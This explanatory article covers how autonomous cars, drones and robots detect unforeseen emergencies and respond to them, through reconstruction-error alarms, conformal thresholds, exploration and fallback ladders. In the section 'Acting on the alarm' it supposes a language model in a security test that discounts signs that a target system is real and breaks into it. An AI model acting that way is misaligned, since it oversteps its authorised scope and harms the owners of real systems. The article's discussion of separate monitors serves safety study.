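# How autonomous agents respond to unforeseen emergencies: detection, exploration and the weighting of recent data

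## What is an unforeseen situation for an autonomous agent?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car or a delivery drone. Engineers prepare it by writing rules for the situations they can think of and by training it on examples, but the rules and examples can't cover every situation. Researchers who work on unforeseen emergencies study how an agent can detect a situation it wasn't prepared for, and what it can do in the few seconds before something goes wrong.

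A car that has learned to drive only in a town with clear streets faces an unforeseen situation when it meets a vending machine standing in the road. In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) built this scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, along with eight others in which the obstacle was a garbage container, a motorcycle, a cash machine or some other stationary object. To test the worst case, they turned off the collision avoidance in the simulator's autopilot, so the car followed the road as if it were empty and never avoided an obstacle on its own.

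An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that turns its observations into actions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write a policy as a map from states to actions, π: S → A. Such a map returns an action for every input, so the car's policy still produces a steering angle and a throttle setting when the image contains a vending machine. The policy has no output that means "I have never seen this", and nothing in training pushed the steering and throttle towards sensible values for such an image.

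That image is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it differs from the data on which the agent trained. It is less clear how different it has to be. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that the field has no agreed precise definition. This is partly because people measure against different things. Hodge and colleagues measure against both the training data and the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. They give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never learn that sign if only a handful of training images show it. The change also doesn't have to be visible. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose actuators slowly degrade, so that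 the same commands produce different motion. A learned model of the drone's flight then becomes dangerously inaccurate, even though the view from the camera stays the same.

An *unforeseen situation* is an out-of-distribution situation for which neither the designers nor the training supplied a tested response. A power cut that darkened nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025 was a borderline case. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis were already programmed to treat dead traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them in a day. But the cars occasionally requested a confirmation check first, and these requests piled up, causing delays that added to the congestion. Waymo had planned for dark signals, but had not sized its confirmation protocol, which dated from early deployment, for thousands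 of them at once.

### Novelty, danger and the lack of a good action

The vending machine is new to the car, it is dangerous, and the car's policy has no good response to it. Each of these properties can occur without the others, but they are easy to confuse because examples so often combine them.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone's failure to recognise an unfamiliar breed of bird far away is much less likely to end in a collision than its failure to see a nearby tree. The bird is new, but the drone is in no danger and can safely keep flying.

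A situation can be dangerous without being new to the agent. In *CUSP*, a study of alarms for off-road robots, Kang and Seo (2026) write that "novelty and hazard do not coincide". Unfamiliar terrain may be safe, and familiar terrain may become unsafe because of how the robot and the ground interact. In one of their test drives, the robot drove onto a sideways slope where nothing visible marked the path as impassable, though it could have stopped before the slope. A similar problem occurred on public roads. On 11 November 2026, California ordered Waymo's cars off its freeways, partly because three of them had driven into an active construction zone near Burlingame. The state's motor vehicle department said this happened despite restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series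 of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Construction zones are a well-known hazard, and the cars could have stayed out of this one.

An agent can also lack a good action even when nothing is new or dangerous. *World Model Failure Classification* gives an example with its companion problem, gauge reading.

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a robot stands in a fixed spot and moves only its camera to try to read a dial. Sometimes glare or shadow makes the dial unreadable, so the robot reports no reading. This is harmless because it avoids a false reading, but the task remains undone. The researchers label these cases "OOD" (out-of-distribution) although they had listed glare and shadow in advance, which suggests that the term is used loosely.

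Car makers already separate two of the properties. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that the standard ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. What Maguire and colleagues call an emergency is both unknown and hazardous. The classification does not include whether the agent has a good action available, which is what the agent most needs to find out in such a scenario.

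What an engineer would really like to know is whether the learned model is about to be wrong. Joris Guerin and colleagues gave this a definition in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). The scope of a model f is the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. A perfect alarm would sound for every input outside this set and for no other. A running system cannot compute this directly because it would need Ω(x), which is what the model is there to estimate, so engineers use novelty as a rough proxy. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a model may handle inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that resemble it. An agent that judges danger by novelty alone will stop for unfamiliar birds and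 drive up the slope because it looks familiar.

### Why more training comes too late

*Continual learning* methods could fill a gap in training by teaching an agent new things while trying to preserve what it already knows. Maguire and colleagues object that these methods need significant time and repeated encounters with the new event. The car could hit the vending machine during any of those encounters.

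Time is the harder constraint. In the simulator, detection happened at an average of about 8 metres from the obstacle. A car travelling at a constant 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. The simulator ran at 20 frames per second, which leaves roughly 29 chances to choose an action. Kang and Seo cite 2.5 seconds as the design value for a human driver to perceive an unexpected hazard and react, so even a person ready to take the wheel might be too slow.

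Physical robots now learn much faster than they used to, but not nearly this fast. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) reports a robot that learned to plug in a charger reliably within 30 minutes of practice and reached 91.7% success at picking up a banana after 40 minutes. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a robot that, after its initial training, adapted to new disturbances within ten minutes, which is about 400 times as long as the car has.

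Some adaptation requires no retraining. In *in-context learning*, a model changes its behaviour in response to instructions or examples in its input. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists this among the ways to specialise a robot at deployment without updating its weights, the numerical values learned in training. This helps the car only if it receives the right instruction and the model can act on it within 1.4 seconds, though retraining is still worthwhile to prepare for the next vending machine.

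### Detecting the emergency and generating a response

When an unforeseen situation arises, an agent has two jobs, which Maguire and colleagues call emergency detection and response generation. They assign these to separate parts of a module that monitors the agent. The detection part receives the camera images and the actions that the policy intends to take. The policy drives until the detection part finds an emergency. The response part then overrides the policy for a fixed number of time-steps, which was 30 (a second and a half) in the driving tests. Their data-driven emergency-response method composes those 30 actions when the emergency occurs.

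It helps to distinguish detection from response because they fail in different ways. In some of the simulated crashes, the manoeuvre was sensible and might have worked if the alarm had come sooner. In San Francisco, the taxis recognised the dark signals, but their response caused delays. Many studies cover only detection or only response. Kang and Seo, for example, built an alarm and left it to a person or the navigation software to slow down or replan. An alarm alone is not enough because, as Sinha and colleagues note, a robot must always choose some action. Standing still is also an action, and it may be a bad choice on a busy road.

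The jobs also tolerate different delays. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone system in which a fast check compares what the drone observes with records of normal operation 20 times a second. A slower language model judges whether an oddity matters, and it runs only when the fast check finds one. Burning debris on a landing pad matters a great deal, even though the drone is able to land on it. The drone can ignore many other oddities and carry on.

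### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Suppose no prepared response fits, so the car has to learn what works by trial and error. It has ten time-steps and only two actions, braking and steering left. Braking earns 0.5 points per step and steering earns 0.8, where more points mean a safer position. The car does not know either figure. It brakes first and observes 0.5.

It can now brake again. This is *exploitation*: repeating what has worked best so far. Or it can steer, which is *exploration*: trying an action whose outcome is uncertain. To compare the two, researchers use *regret*, the total reward lost compared with a stated reference. The reference might be a mentor's choices. Here it is the best possible sequence, steering all ten times, which earns 8 points. If r* is the reward of the best action and r_t the reward at step t, then

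regret = Σ (r* − r_t)

A car that brakes ten times earns 5 points and has a regret of 3. If it instead tries steering at the second step and stays with it, it earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7 points, for a regret of 0.3. If steering had been worth only 0.2 points, the car would have lost 0.3 points by trying it and then gone back to braking.

So with n steps left, trying the other action gains 0.3n points if it turns out better and loses 0.3 if it turns out worse. With nine steps left, the possible gain is 2.7 points and the possible loss is 0.3. On the last step both are 0.3, so at even odds the agent has no reason to try. Exploration is therefore less useful in an emergency, which leaves few steps in which to use what the agent learns. This calculation also assumes that a bad try loses only 0.3 points. If steering left put the car in front of a lorry, there would be no later steps in which to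 make up the loss.

### Predicting the result of an untried action

A real car has far more than two actions. In Maguire and colleagues' simulations, an action is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, one for braking and throttle and one for steering, and the car cannot try them all in 30 time-steps. It has to use the few actions it has tried to guess about the rest.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a predicted outcome and an uncertainty for every untried action. It assumes that similar actions have similar outcomes. A function k(a, b), the *kernel*, sets how strongly the outcomes of actions a and b vary together. Its value is high for similar actions and close to zero for very different ones. The model treats the outcomes of any finite set of actions as one draw from a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances given by the kernel. Near an action that the agent has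 tried, the prediction moves towards the observed result and the uncertainty shrinks. Far from all tried actions, both stay close to their initial values.

Let the starting prediction, or prior mean, be zero everywhere. The agent tries one action x₁ and observes the outcome y₁. For any action x the model then gives

mean = k(x, x₁) · y₁ / (k(x₁, x₁) + noise)

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + noise)

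where "noise" is the variance of the measurement error.

In this example, the car controls only its steering, x, where 0 is full left, 0.5 is straight ahead and 1 is full right. It steers moderately left, x₁ = 0.3, and observes y₁ = 2 on a scale where higher is better. The noise is 0.01 and the kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 0.08), which equals 1 when a and b are the same. For x = 0.4, k(0.4, 0.3) = 0.8825, so the predicted y has mean 0.8825 × 2 / 1.01 = 1.75 and variance 1 − 0.7788 / 1.01 = 0.23. The same calculation for two other steering values gives the rest of this table.

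| Steering x | k(x, x₁) | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (already tried) | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

From one try to the left, the car has learned a lot about steering slightly less to the left and almost nothing about steering hard right. The outcome y₁ does not appear in the variance, so a bad result would have reduced the uncertainty as much as this good one did. Time appears in neither formula, so a result from 25 steps ago, when the obstacle was still some way off, counts as much as the latest one.

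The noise setting determines how far a single result can move the prediction. Maguire and colleagues started each response with a mean of zero, a variance of 0.01 everywhere and a noise of 0.01. If the kernel keeps that starting variance, the first observation moves the prediction for the same action only halfway from zero to y₁ (0.01 · y₁ / 0.02 = y₁ / 2), which is cautious for a search that lasts a second and a half.

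For the car in the table, steering at 0.4 has a good predicted result with moderate uncertainty, while the result of steering at 0.9 is very uncertain. The car chooses which to try next using an acquisition function, which gives each action a score that combines its predicted result and the uncertainty.

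## How can an agent tell that it is in one?

A policy gives no warning when an image is strange, so a second model is often used to measure how familiar the current observation is. Maguire and colleagues use a neural network to copy each camera image, and they treat a bad copy as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

### Copying the camera image

An *autoencoder* is a neural network made of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent vector, and a decoder, which approximately redraws the image from that list alone. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the network can only copy images accurately by learning what its training images have in common. If they all show empty streets, the decoder learns to draw empty streets, and its copy of a street with a vending machine should be poor. The difference between an image and its copy is the *reconstruction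 error*.

This error has been used to keep moving robots safe since at least *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017). The paper's robot steered with a deep neural network in familiar places and reverted to a cautious prior behaviour when the autoencoder flagged an image as novel. In familiar types of environment, it drove 50% faster than the cautious behaviour alone would have allowed, because the alarm let it use the faster policy wherever the training applied.

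Maguire and colleagues use a *variational* autoencoder. Its encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the latent vector, and the network draws the number at random from the Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. Training reduces the copying error while keeping these distributions close to a standard Gaussian. Because the draw is random, the same image gives a slightly different error each time.

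To collect normal images, they let the simulator's autopilot drive around the obstacle-free town for an hour, choosing its turns at random. At 20 frames a second this gave 72,000 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the network went through the whole set 182 times. Once the car is in use, the network copies each new image, and the monitor computes the mean squared error over all pixel values:

e_t = (1/P) Σ (I_t,k − Ĩ_t,k)²

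Here I_t,k is the k-th value in the image at time t, Ĩ_t,k is the corresponding value in the copy, and P is the number of values, which is 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 for three colour channels. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a copy that is off by 5 everywhere has an error of 25.

### Where to set the threshold

No copy is perfect, so engineers need a limit above which an error counts as abnormal. One way to find it is to record the errors on an empty road, fit a probability distribution to them and read off a high percentile. In an example for one stretch of road, Maguire and colleagues fitted a Burr distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. With their fitted values, the share of normal frames that have an error below e is

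F(e) = (1 + ((e + 0.103) / 25.985)^−16.926)^−1.115

This gives F(26) ≈ 0.5, so about half of the normal frames have an error below 26. F reaches 0.995 at e = 35.65, which is the 99.5% limit. On the empty road, one frame in 200 still exceeds this limit.

The car takes 20 images a second, and one in 200 normal frames looks abnormal. If a single frame could trigger the alarm, there would be 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 false alarms per second, or one every ten seconds. That is 360 abnormal-looking frames in an hour of ordinary driving. Each alarm starts an emergency response that controls the car for a second and a half, so if the alarms were spread out, the car would spend about an eighth of its time responding to false alarms. The count is also sensitive to small changes in the limit. Maguire and colleagues used a rounder limit of 35 when they tested this scenario, and by the same formula about 490 normal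 frames an hour would exceed it.

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms, but the obstacle then has to look stranger, and usually be closer, before the alarm sounds. If the limit is too high, the alarm never sounds.

The right limit also depends on the place. Maguire and colleagues chose a limit by hand for each test road, based on the errors they had seen there without obstacles. The limits ranged from 29 to 38, so an error of 33 would have counted as abnormal at one location and normal at another. This works in a simulated town that the autoencoder has already seen in full, but a real car would need a limit that also held on new streets and in bad weather, or a way to adjust it while driving.

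### Forecasting the error

Waiting for several abnormal frames in a row reduces false alarms. If each normal frame had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit, any given three in a row would all exceed it with probability 0.005³, or one in eight million. At 20 frames a second, that is about one false alarm every 111 hours. In practice, the improvement would be much smaller, because neighbouring frames are not independent. A strange shadow that pushes one frame over the limit will probably do the same to the next ten. Waiting also brings the car closer to the obstacle, by 28 centimetres per frame at 20 km/h.

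Maguire and colleagues' detector asks for several values above the limit, but these are forecasts of future errors. At every time-step, it does the following:

1. It takes the last 15 reconstruction errors, which cover three quarters of a second.
2. It fits a second-order polynomial, a + bi + ci², to them.
3. It extends this curve 7 time-steps into the future, or 0.35 seconds.
4. It raises the alarm if at least the last 3 of the 7 forecasts exceed the limit.

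As the car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle fills more of the image and the error rises. The curve shows this rise before the error reaches the limit. When the curve is rising, the lowest of the last three forecasts is the one for five steps ahead, so the alarm sounds when the error is forecast to be over the limit within a quarter of a second. If the forecast is right, this gains about 1.4 metres at 20 km/h, which is useful because the average alarm came 8 metres from the obstacle.

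Forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach, so Maguire and colleagues require more than one to exceed the limit. For example, suppose that 14 of the last 15 errors are exactly 26, the limit is 35.65, and the newest error is a random spike. If only the last forecast had to exceed the limit, a spike to about 32 would set off the alarm. If all three forecasts had to exceed it, the spike would have to reach about 33.5.

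Both spikes are below the limit. If the newest error is 34, the fitted curve bends upwards and the last three forecasts are 36.3, 38.0 and 39.8, so the detector raises the alarm although no measured error has crossed the limit. Because all three forecasts lie on one curve, a single bad frame at the end of the window can raise them together, so the rule gives much less protection than three separate measurements would. Smoothing the errors first, or also requiring a measured error above the limit, would reduce this problem but delay the alarm.

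It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because Maguire and colleagues do not report how often the detector went off on an empty road. They tested it in 180 runs at 20 km/h, all with an obstacle in the car's path. In further runs at 30 km/h, they triggered the responses by hand to compare them from the same starting point. These experiments show that the detector can pick up an obstacle in time for the car to react, but not whether false alarms would be too frequent for ordinary driving.

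### Hazards that copy well and harmless things that don't

Reconstruction error measures differences in pixel values, which are only loosely related to danger. A large, bright mural on a familiar wall could produce a big error without threatening the car, and a grey box on a grey road could produce a small error even though the car might hit it.

The obstacle's size matters too, because the error is averaged over the whole image. Suppose the normal error is 26 and an obstacle covers 8 by 8 pixels, which is 1.6% of the image. To raise the average to 35.65, the copy has to be off by about 25 brightness levels throughout that patch. At twice the distance, the same obstacle covers 4 by 4 pixels, and the copy has to be off by about 50. Averaging over all pixels therefore makes small or distant obstacles hard to detect, even when the autoencoder copies them badly.

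An autoencoder may also copy unfamiliar inputs well. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show how this can happen with data far from anything in the training set. In their simplest case, all the training points (x₁, x₂) lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. An autoencoder can store such a point as the average of its two coordinates, then output that number twice. It copies both (3, 3) and (1000, 1000) perfectly, however far (1000, 1000) is from the training points. But it returns (3, 5) as (4, 4), with a mean squared error of 1, so (3, 5) is rated as more anomalous than (1000, 1000).

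The autoencoder has learned to copy data along a certain direction, but its training doesn't mark where the normal data stop along that direction. Bouman and Heskes prove that the same thing happens with any autoencoder whose layers are all linear. Most modern networks are non-linear, but many use artificial neurons called ReLUs, which output zero below some point and rise in a straight line above it. Beyond the edge of the training data, these neurons can stop switching on and off. When that happens, the network behaves like a linear one and can miss anomalies in the same way.

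They also found the problem in images. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched its latent space for places where it copied its own output unusually well. One of these produced a shape that looked like none of the three digits. The autoencoder copied this shape with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A detector that relied on this error would have ranked the shape as more normal than every training image.

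Bouman and Heskes built this image on purpose, so we can't infer from it how often a camera would record one like it. The failure also didn't appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, and sometimes it vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. This makes the failure harder to rule out, since a detector can work well in tests and still miss some unfamiliar images. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such images before relying on an autoencoder. They tested ordinary autoencoders, but cite earlier work in which variational autoencoders also missed some unfamiliar data completely.

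A small error is therefore weak evidence that a scene is normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in agents that learn by trial and error, warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability that a scene is abnormal. For example, an error twice as large does not mean that an emergency is twice as likely.

Some changes, such as the slow degradation of a drone's actuators, don't appear in the image. To detect these, an engineer can give the autoencoder a record of the drone's recent movements. Another option in *OOD-RL-Bench* is to train several models to predict what happens next, each on a different random sample of the same data, and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where training data were scarce or where the agent's actions have begun to have different effects.

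The agent also can't work out where the unfamiliar thing is from a single error for the whole image. For robots that navigate by camera, *Fare* (2025) describes a detector that also identifies which part of the image caused the alarm, so the robot can take the location into account in its recovery behaviour.

### Predicting failure

*Vision-language-action models* are policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pot on the stove", and output a robot's movements. People use them because they can attempt tasks that were not in their training. A novelty alarm would therefore go off on nearly every new task, including those the robot was about to complete. The robots still need some kind of alarm, because *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed at roughly 80 to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of unfamiliar ones.

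This paper's detector, also called SAFE, predicts whether the robot will fail. Its input is the list of numbers in the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into an action. The researchers recorded many runs and labelled each a success or a failure, without marking when things went wrong. They trained a small network to give high scores to the failed runs and low scores to the successful ones. In one version, the network gives each time-step a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total. This takes less than a millisecond per step.

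In simulation, the researchers tested SAFE on tasks it had not seen in training. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%, the best of the older methods reached 73.9%, and SAFE reached 78.0%. RND, a method that learns what normal features look like, fell from 74.6% on familiar tasks to 66.0% on new ones. A policy's internal features therefore seem to contain some signs of trouble that carry over from one task to another. But 78% is far from reliable, and the gain over the simpler methods is modest.

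SAFE also has to learn from failures. A robot arm can drop a pot dozens of times to produce training data, and the researchers recorded 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real arm. Car crashes can be repeated like this only in a simulator. An autoencoder needs only normal images, which is a big advantage when nobody has seen the emergency before.

### A limit on false alarms

*SAFE* sets the alarm threshold by *conformal prediction*, a way to turn any score into an alarm with a known limit on its rate of false alarms. A simple version works as follows. Engineers collect successful runs and use some of them to find the average score μ_t at each time-step t. For each of the remaining n runs, they write down the largest amount by which the score ever rose above this average. They sort these n amounts from smallest to largest and choose the one in position

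k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the false-alarm rate that they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If h is the chosen amount, the alarm sounds when the score exceeds μ_t + h. SAFE uses a more general form, in which the width of the band can also change over time.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the robot makes a new successful run under the same conditions as the other 19, its largest rise is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 10%. This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the order of the runs would not change how likely they are. It does not assume any particular shape for the distribution, so there is no need to find a Burr curve that fits.

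The guarantee also covers a whole run, whereas the 99.5% limit on reconstruction error applies to each frame separately. If frames were independent, a detector with a 0.5% false-alarm rate per frame would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in ten seconds. Conformal calibration avoids this accumulation because it uses the highest value from each run.

The guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures. The method sets its threshold from successful runs alone, so even a useless detector that gave every run the same low score would satisfy the guarantee. With n successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that the method can guarantee with a finite threshold is 1/(n + 1), so with 14 runs it can't guarantee a rate below about 7%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a thousand would take at least 999 successful runs.

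### When conditions change after calibration

An unforeseen situation breaks exchangeability. If engineers calibrate a detector on tidy tables and the robot then works on cluttered ones, the scores of successful runs may rise, and the limit on false alarms no longer holds. The scores of failed runs may change too. SAFE's tests on new tasks used thresholds from familiar tasks, so the formal guarantee did not strictly apply.

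In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the detector more robust by adding altered runs to its training and calibration data. They placed extra objects on the table, changed the background or reworded the instruction, and let the policy try the task again. They then tested the detector on a real robot arm under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The results table covers two policies, π0 and π0-FAST. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures that the detector caught, and 1 is a perfect score.

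| Detector | π0: F1 | π0: ROC area | π0-FAST: F1 | π0-FAST: ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

They computed the ROC areas from a range of settings of α, so these figures are not comparable with the 78.0% above.

The altered runs helped with both policies. For π0, however, a rule that always predicts failure has a better F1 than either detector. The rule scores well because about 58% of the π0 runs failed, as its F1 implies, but it would be useless in practice because it would stop every run. At α = 0.1, a setting meant to keep false alarms rare, SAFE's F1 for π0 was 0.17 and SAFECAST's was 0.30. With that many failures in the test, scores this low mean that both detectors missed most of them.

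When Rajaprakash and colleagues also varied the lighting and table textures, among other things, the detector generally did worse than with extra objects and reworded instructions alone. Simulation was more useful. A detector that they trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real runs had an F1 of 0.52, against 0.48 for one that used only real runs. This is encouraging for cars, because engineers can mostly collect their failures only in a simulator. But Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and that performance may still drop under changes unlike the ones they added. Someone has to think of a change before adding it, so this approach can narrow the range of unforeseen situations but can't cover all of them.

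### Acting on the alarm

A signal of novelty helps only if the agent acts on it. Suppose a language model is running a security test, and its instructions describe every system it can reach as simulated. The model then finds signs that one of the systems is real. If it gives those signs too little weight, it will continue the test and may break into a real system, despite having enough evidence to stop.

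In this example, the same model receives the evidence and determines how much weight it gets. Maguire and colleagues avoid this with a separate monitor that the policy can't override. But a false alarm from the monitor also takes control away from a policy that was driving well.

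## When is a prepared fallback enough?

A *fallback* is a response that engineers specify or train before deployment, such as stopping, pulling over or switching to a backup controller. In many emergencies it is hard to improve on, because engineers can test it thousands of times in advance, it starts as soon as the emergency is detected, and it needs no data from the emergency.

The car approaching a vending machine at 20 km/h gets its alarm about 8 metres away. Firm braking on a dry road, at 6 metres per second squared, stops it in v²/2a = 5.6²/12 = 2.6 metres, so it can avoid the machine without knowing what it is. At 50 km/h, the same braking takes 16 metres, so if the alarm still came at 8 metres, the car would hit the machine at about 35 km/h.

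A fallback is enough if the alarm comes early enough to carry it out and if its safety doesn't depend on whatever made the situation unfamiliar. The second condition is hard to establish. Hodge and colleagues warn against assuming that safety guarantees still hold once a system leaves the conditions it was designed for, and an emergency may lie well outside them. Braking tests, for example, show that braking works on the roads and with the loads tested. Someone still has to argue that the emergency resembles those tests in the ways that matter, such as road grip and the distance to the car behind.

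### Stop, recover, replan, escalate

An agent can have several fallbacks and try them in order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a robot whose policy and planning software propose up to 16 short sequences of actions. A learned model ranks the sequences by predicted risk and progress. A set of fixed checks, called the *shield*, removes any sequence that would hit something, tip the robot over or exceed the limits of its joints. If no sequence is left, the robot goes through a ladder of four fallbacks until one succeeds:

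1. It stops, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for every state in which the robot is meant to operate.
2. It reverses along its recent path to the last state in which some sequence passed the checks.
3. It plans again with more candidate sequences and a shorter horizon.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control and saves its observations for later analysis.

The first step is available only because the shield also checks stopping distance. If a robot needs half a metre to stop from its current speed, the shield rejects a movement that would end 40 centimetres from a wall at that speed, even though the movement touches nothing. Without this check, the robot could reach a state in which every action leads to a collision, and the ladder would start too late to prevent one. The shield takes 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, while a full decision with the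 learned ranking typically takes 590, so the robot can stop without waiting for the ranking.

This all assumes that the shield has a cautious model of the robot and a correct map of the free space around it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. Many unforeseen situations are like these. The ladder starts only when every action fails the checks, so it doesn't help when a dangerous action passes them.

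In 600 simulated episodes per configuration, adding the shield and the ladder to the policy reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 18% to 4%. Zhong and colleagues have not tried the system on a real robot.

### Learning a fallback

Engineers can program a simple fallback like braking by hand, but they train more complex ones, such as climbing stairs without vision. An early example of a trained fallback is *Recovery RL* (2020), which uses two policies. The task policy pursues only the reward, while the recovery policy takes over when the agent is likely to break a safety constraint and guides it back to safety. Recovery RL learns where violations tend to happen from data collected before the task policy starts training.

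"Recovery RL" compares its method with five older ones that optimised reward and safety jointly. Its ratio of task successes to safety violations was 2 to 20 times higher in simulation, and 3 times higher on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. But recorded violations determine when the recovery policy takes over, so it may never get control if a new hazard looks nothing like them.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, train a fallback for a four-legged robot that loses its sight. The robot normally uses a depth camera to climb and jump, and when the images become unreliable, it walks by feel, using its joint positions and the motion of its body. Training has two stages:

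1. A teacher policy learns to walk in simulation with an accurate map of the terrain. On ordinary ground such as slopes and stairs, the simulator hides the map in about 40% of the runs, so the teacher also learns to walk without it.
2. A student policy learns to copy the teacher using camera images. The simulator blacks out some images and adds noise or false patches to others. The student also learns to give each moment a score, near 1 for good images and near 0 for bad ones.

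When the score falls below 0.5, a gate closes and replaces everything derived from the camera with zeros. The gate reopens only when the score reaches 0.8, which stops it from switching rapidly between open and closed.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues heavily corrupted the robot's images on five kinds of ordinary terrain, and the robot still succeeded in 95 to 100% of episodes. When they removed the gate and the uncertainty estimate behind it, the robot succeeded in 73 to 96%. When the teacher had never practised without the map, the robot always failed. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising the fallback rather than from detecting when to use it.

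They also ran 180 trials on a real robot, with disturbances such as a covered lens, a flashlight and a waving mirror. Judging by their reported success rates, 7 trials failed, all on stairs, and 5 of those involved motion blur. This is encouraging, but they ran only five trials for each combination of disturbance, speed and surface. A robot that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all five.

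The gate missed 3% of the corrupted time-steps when the corruption was of a kind used in training, but 24% when it consisted of new patterns (stripes and shapes resembling reflections). The robot also has no blind fallback for some terrain, such as gaps. It can feel a stair when its foot touches it, but it can't feel the far side of a gap before it jumps. If the camera fails just before a gap, walking on by feel could take the robot over the edge.

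### Choosing a fallback with a language model

A drone might be able to land in a car park or a field, and the better choice depends on what has gone wrong. Sinha and colleagues leave this choice to the slower language model in their drone system, AESOP. Engineers give the system a set of *recovery regions*, places where the drone can safely remain. When the fast check finds something unusual, the language model decides whether the drone should carry on or head for one of these regions.

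The drone keeps moving while the model works, so a region within reach at the time of the alarm may be out of reach when the answer arrives. To prevent this, AESOP assumes that the answer takes at most K time-steps. It plans one route to each region and makes all the routes share their first K steps, so the drone can fly the shared part until the answer arrives and still follow any of the routes. In practice, the drone usually slows down, which is mild enough that an occasional false alarm does little harm.

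Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the number of steps in the plan. The proof assumes that the model of the drone's motion is correct, that a feasible plan existed at the start and that the language model's answer arrives in time. In 500 simulated scenarios, with 4-second plans and 1.5 seconds allowed for the language model to answer, the drone reached the chosen region every time. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

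The 100% figure doesn't show that the language model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions, the best model, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, failed to call for a fallback in 11% of the dangerous cases. Queries from the real drone's computer took an average of 18.9 seconds with GPT-4 and 3.1 seconds with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, so neither would have met the 1.5-second limit. The tests date from 2024, but even a response in 1.5 seconds would have come too late for the car, which had 1.4 seconds before it reached the vending machine.

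*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. This distinction is useful for assessing AESOP, which has a formal guarantee for the flight to the region but only test scores for the choice of region.

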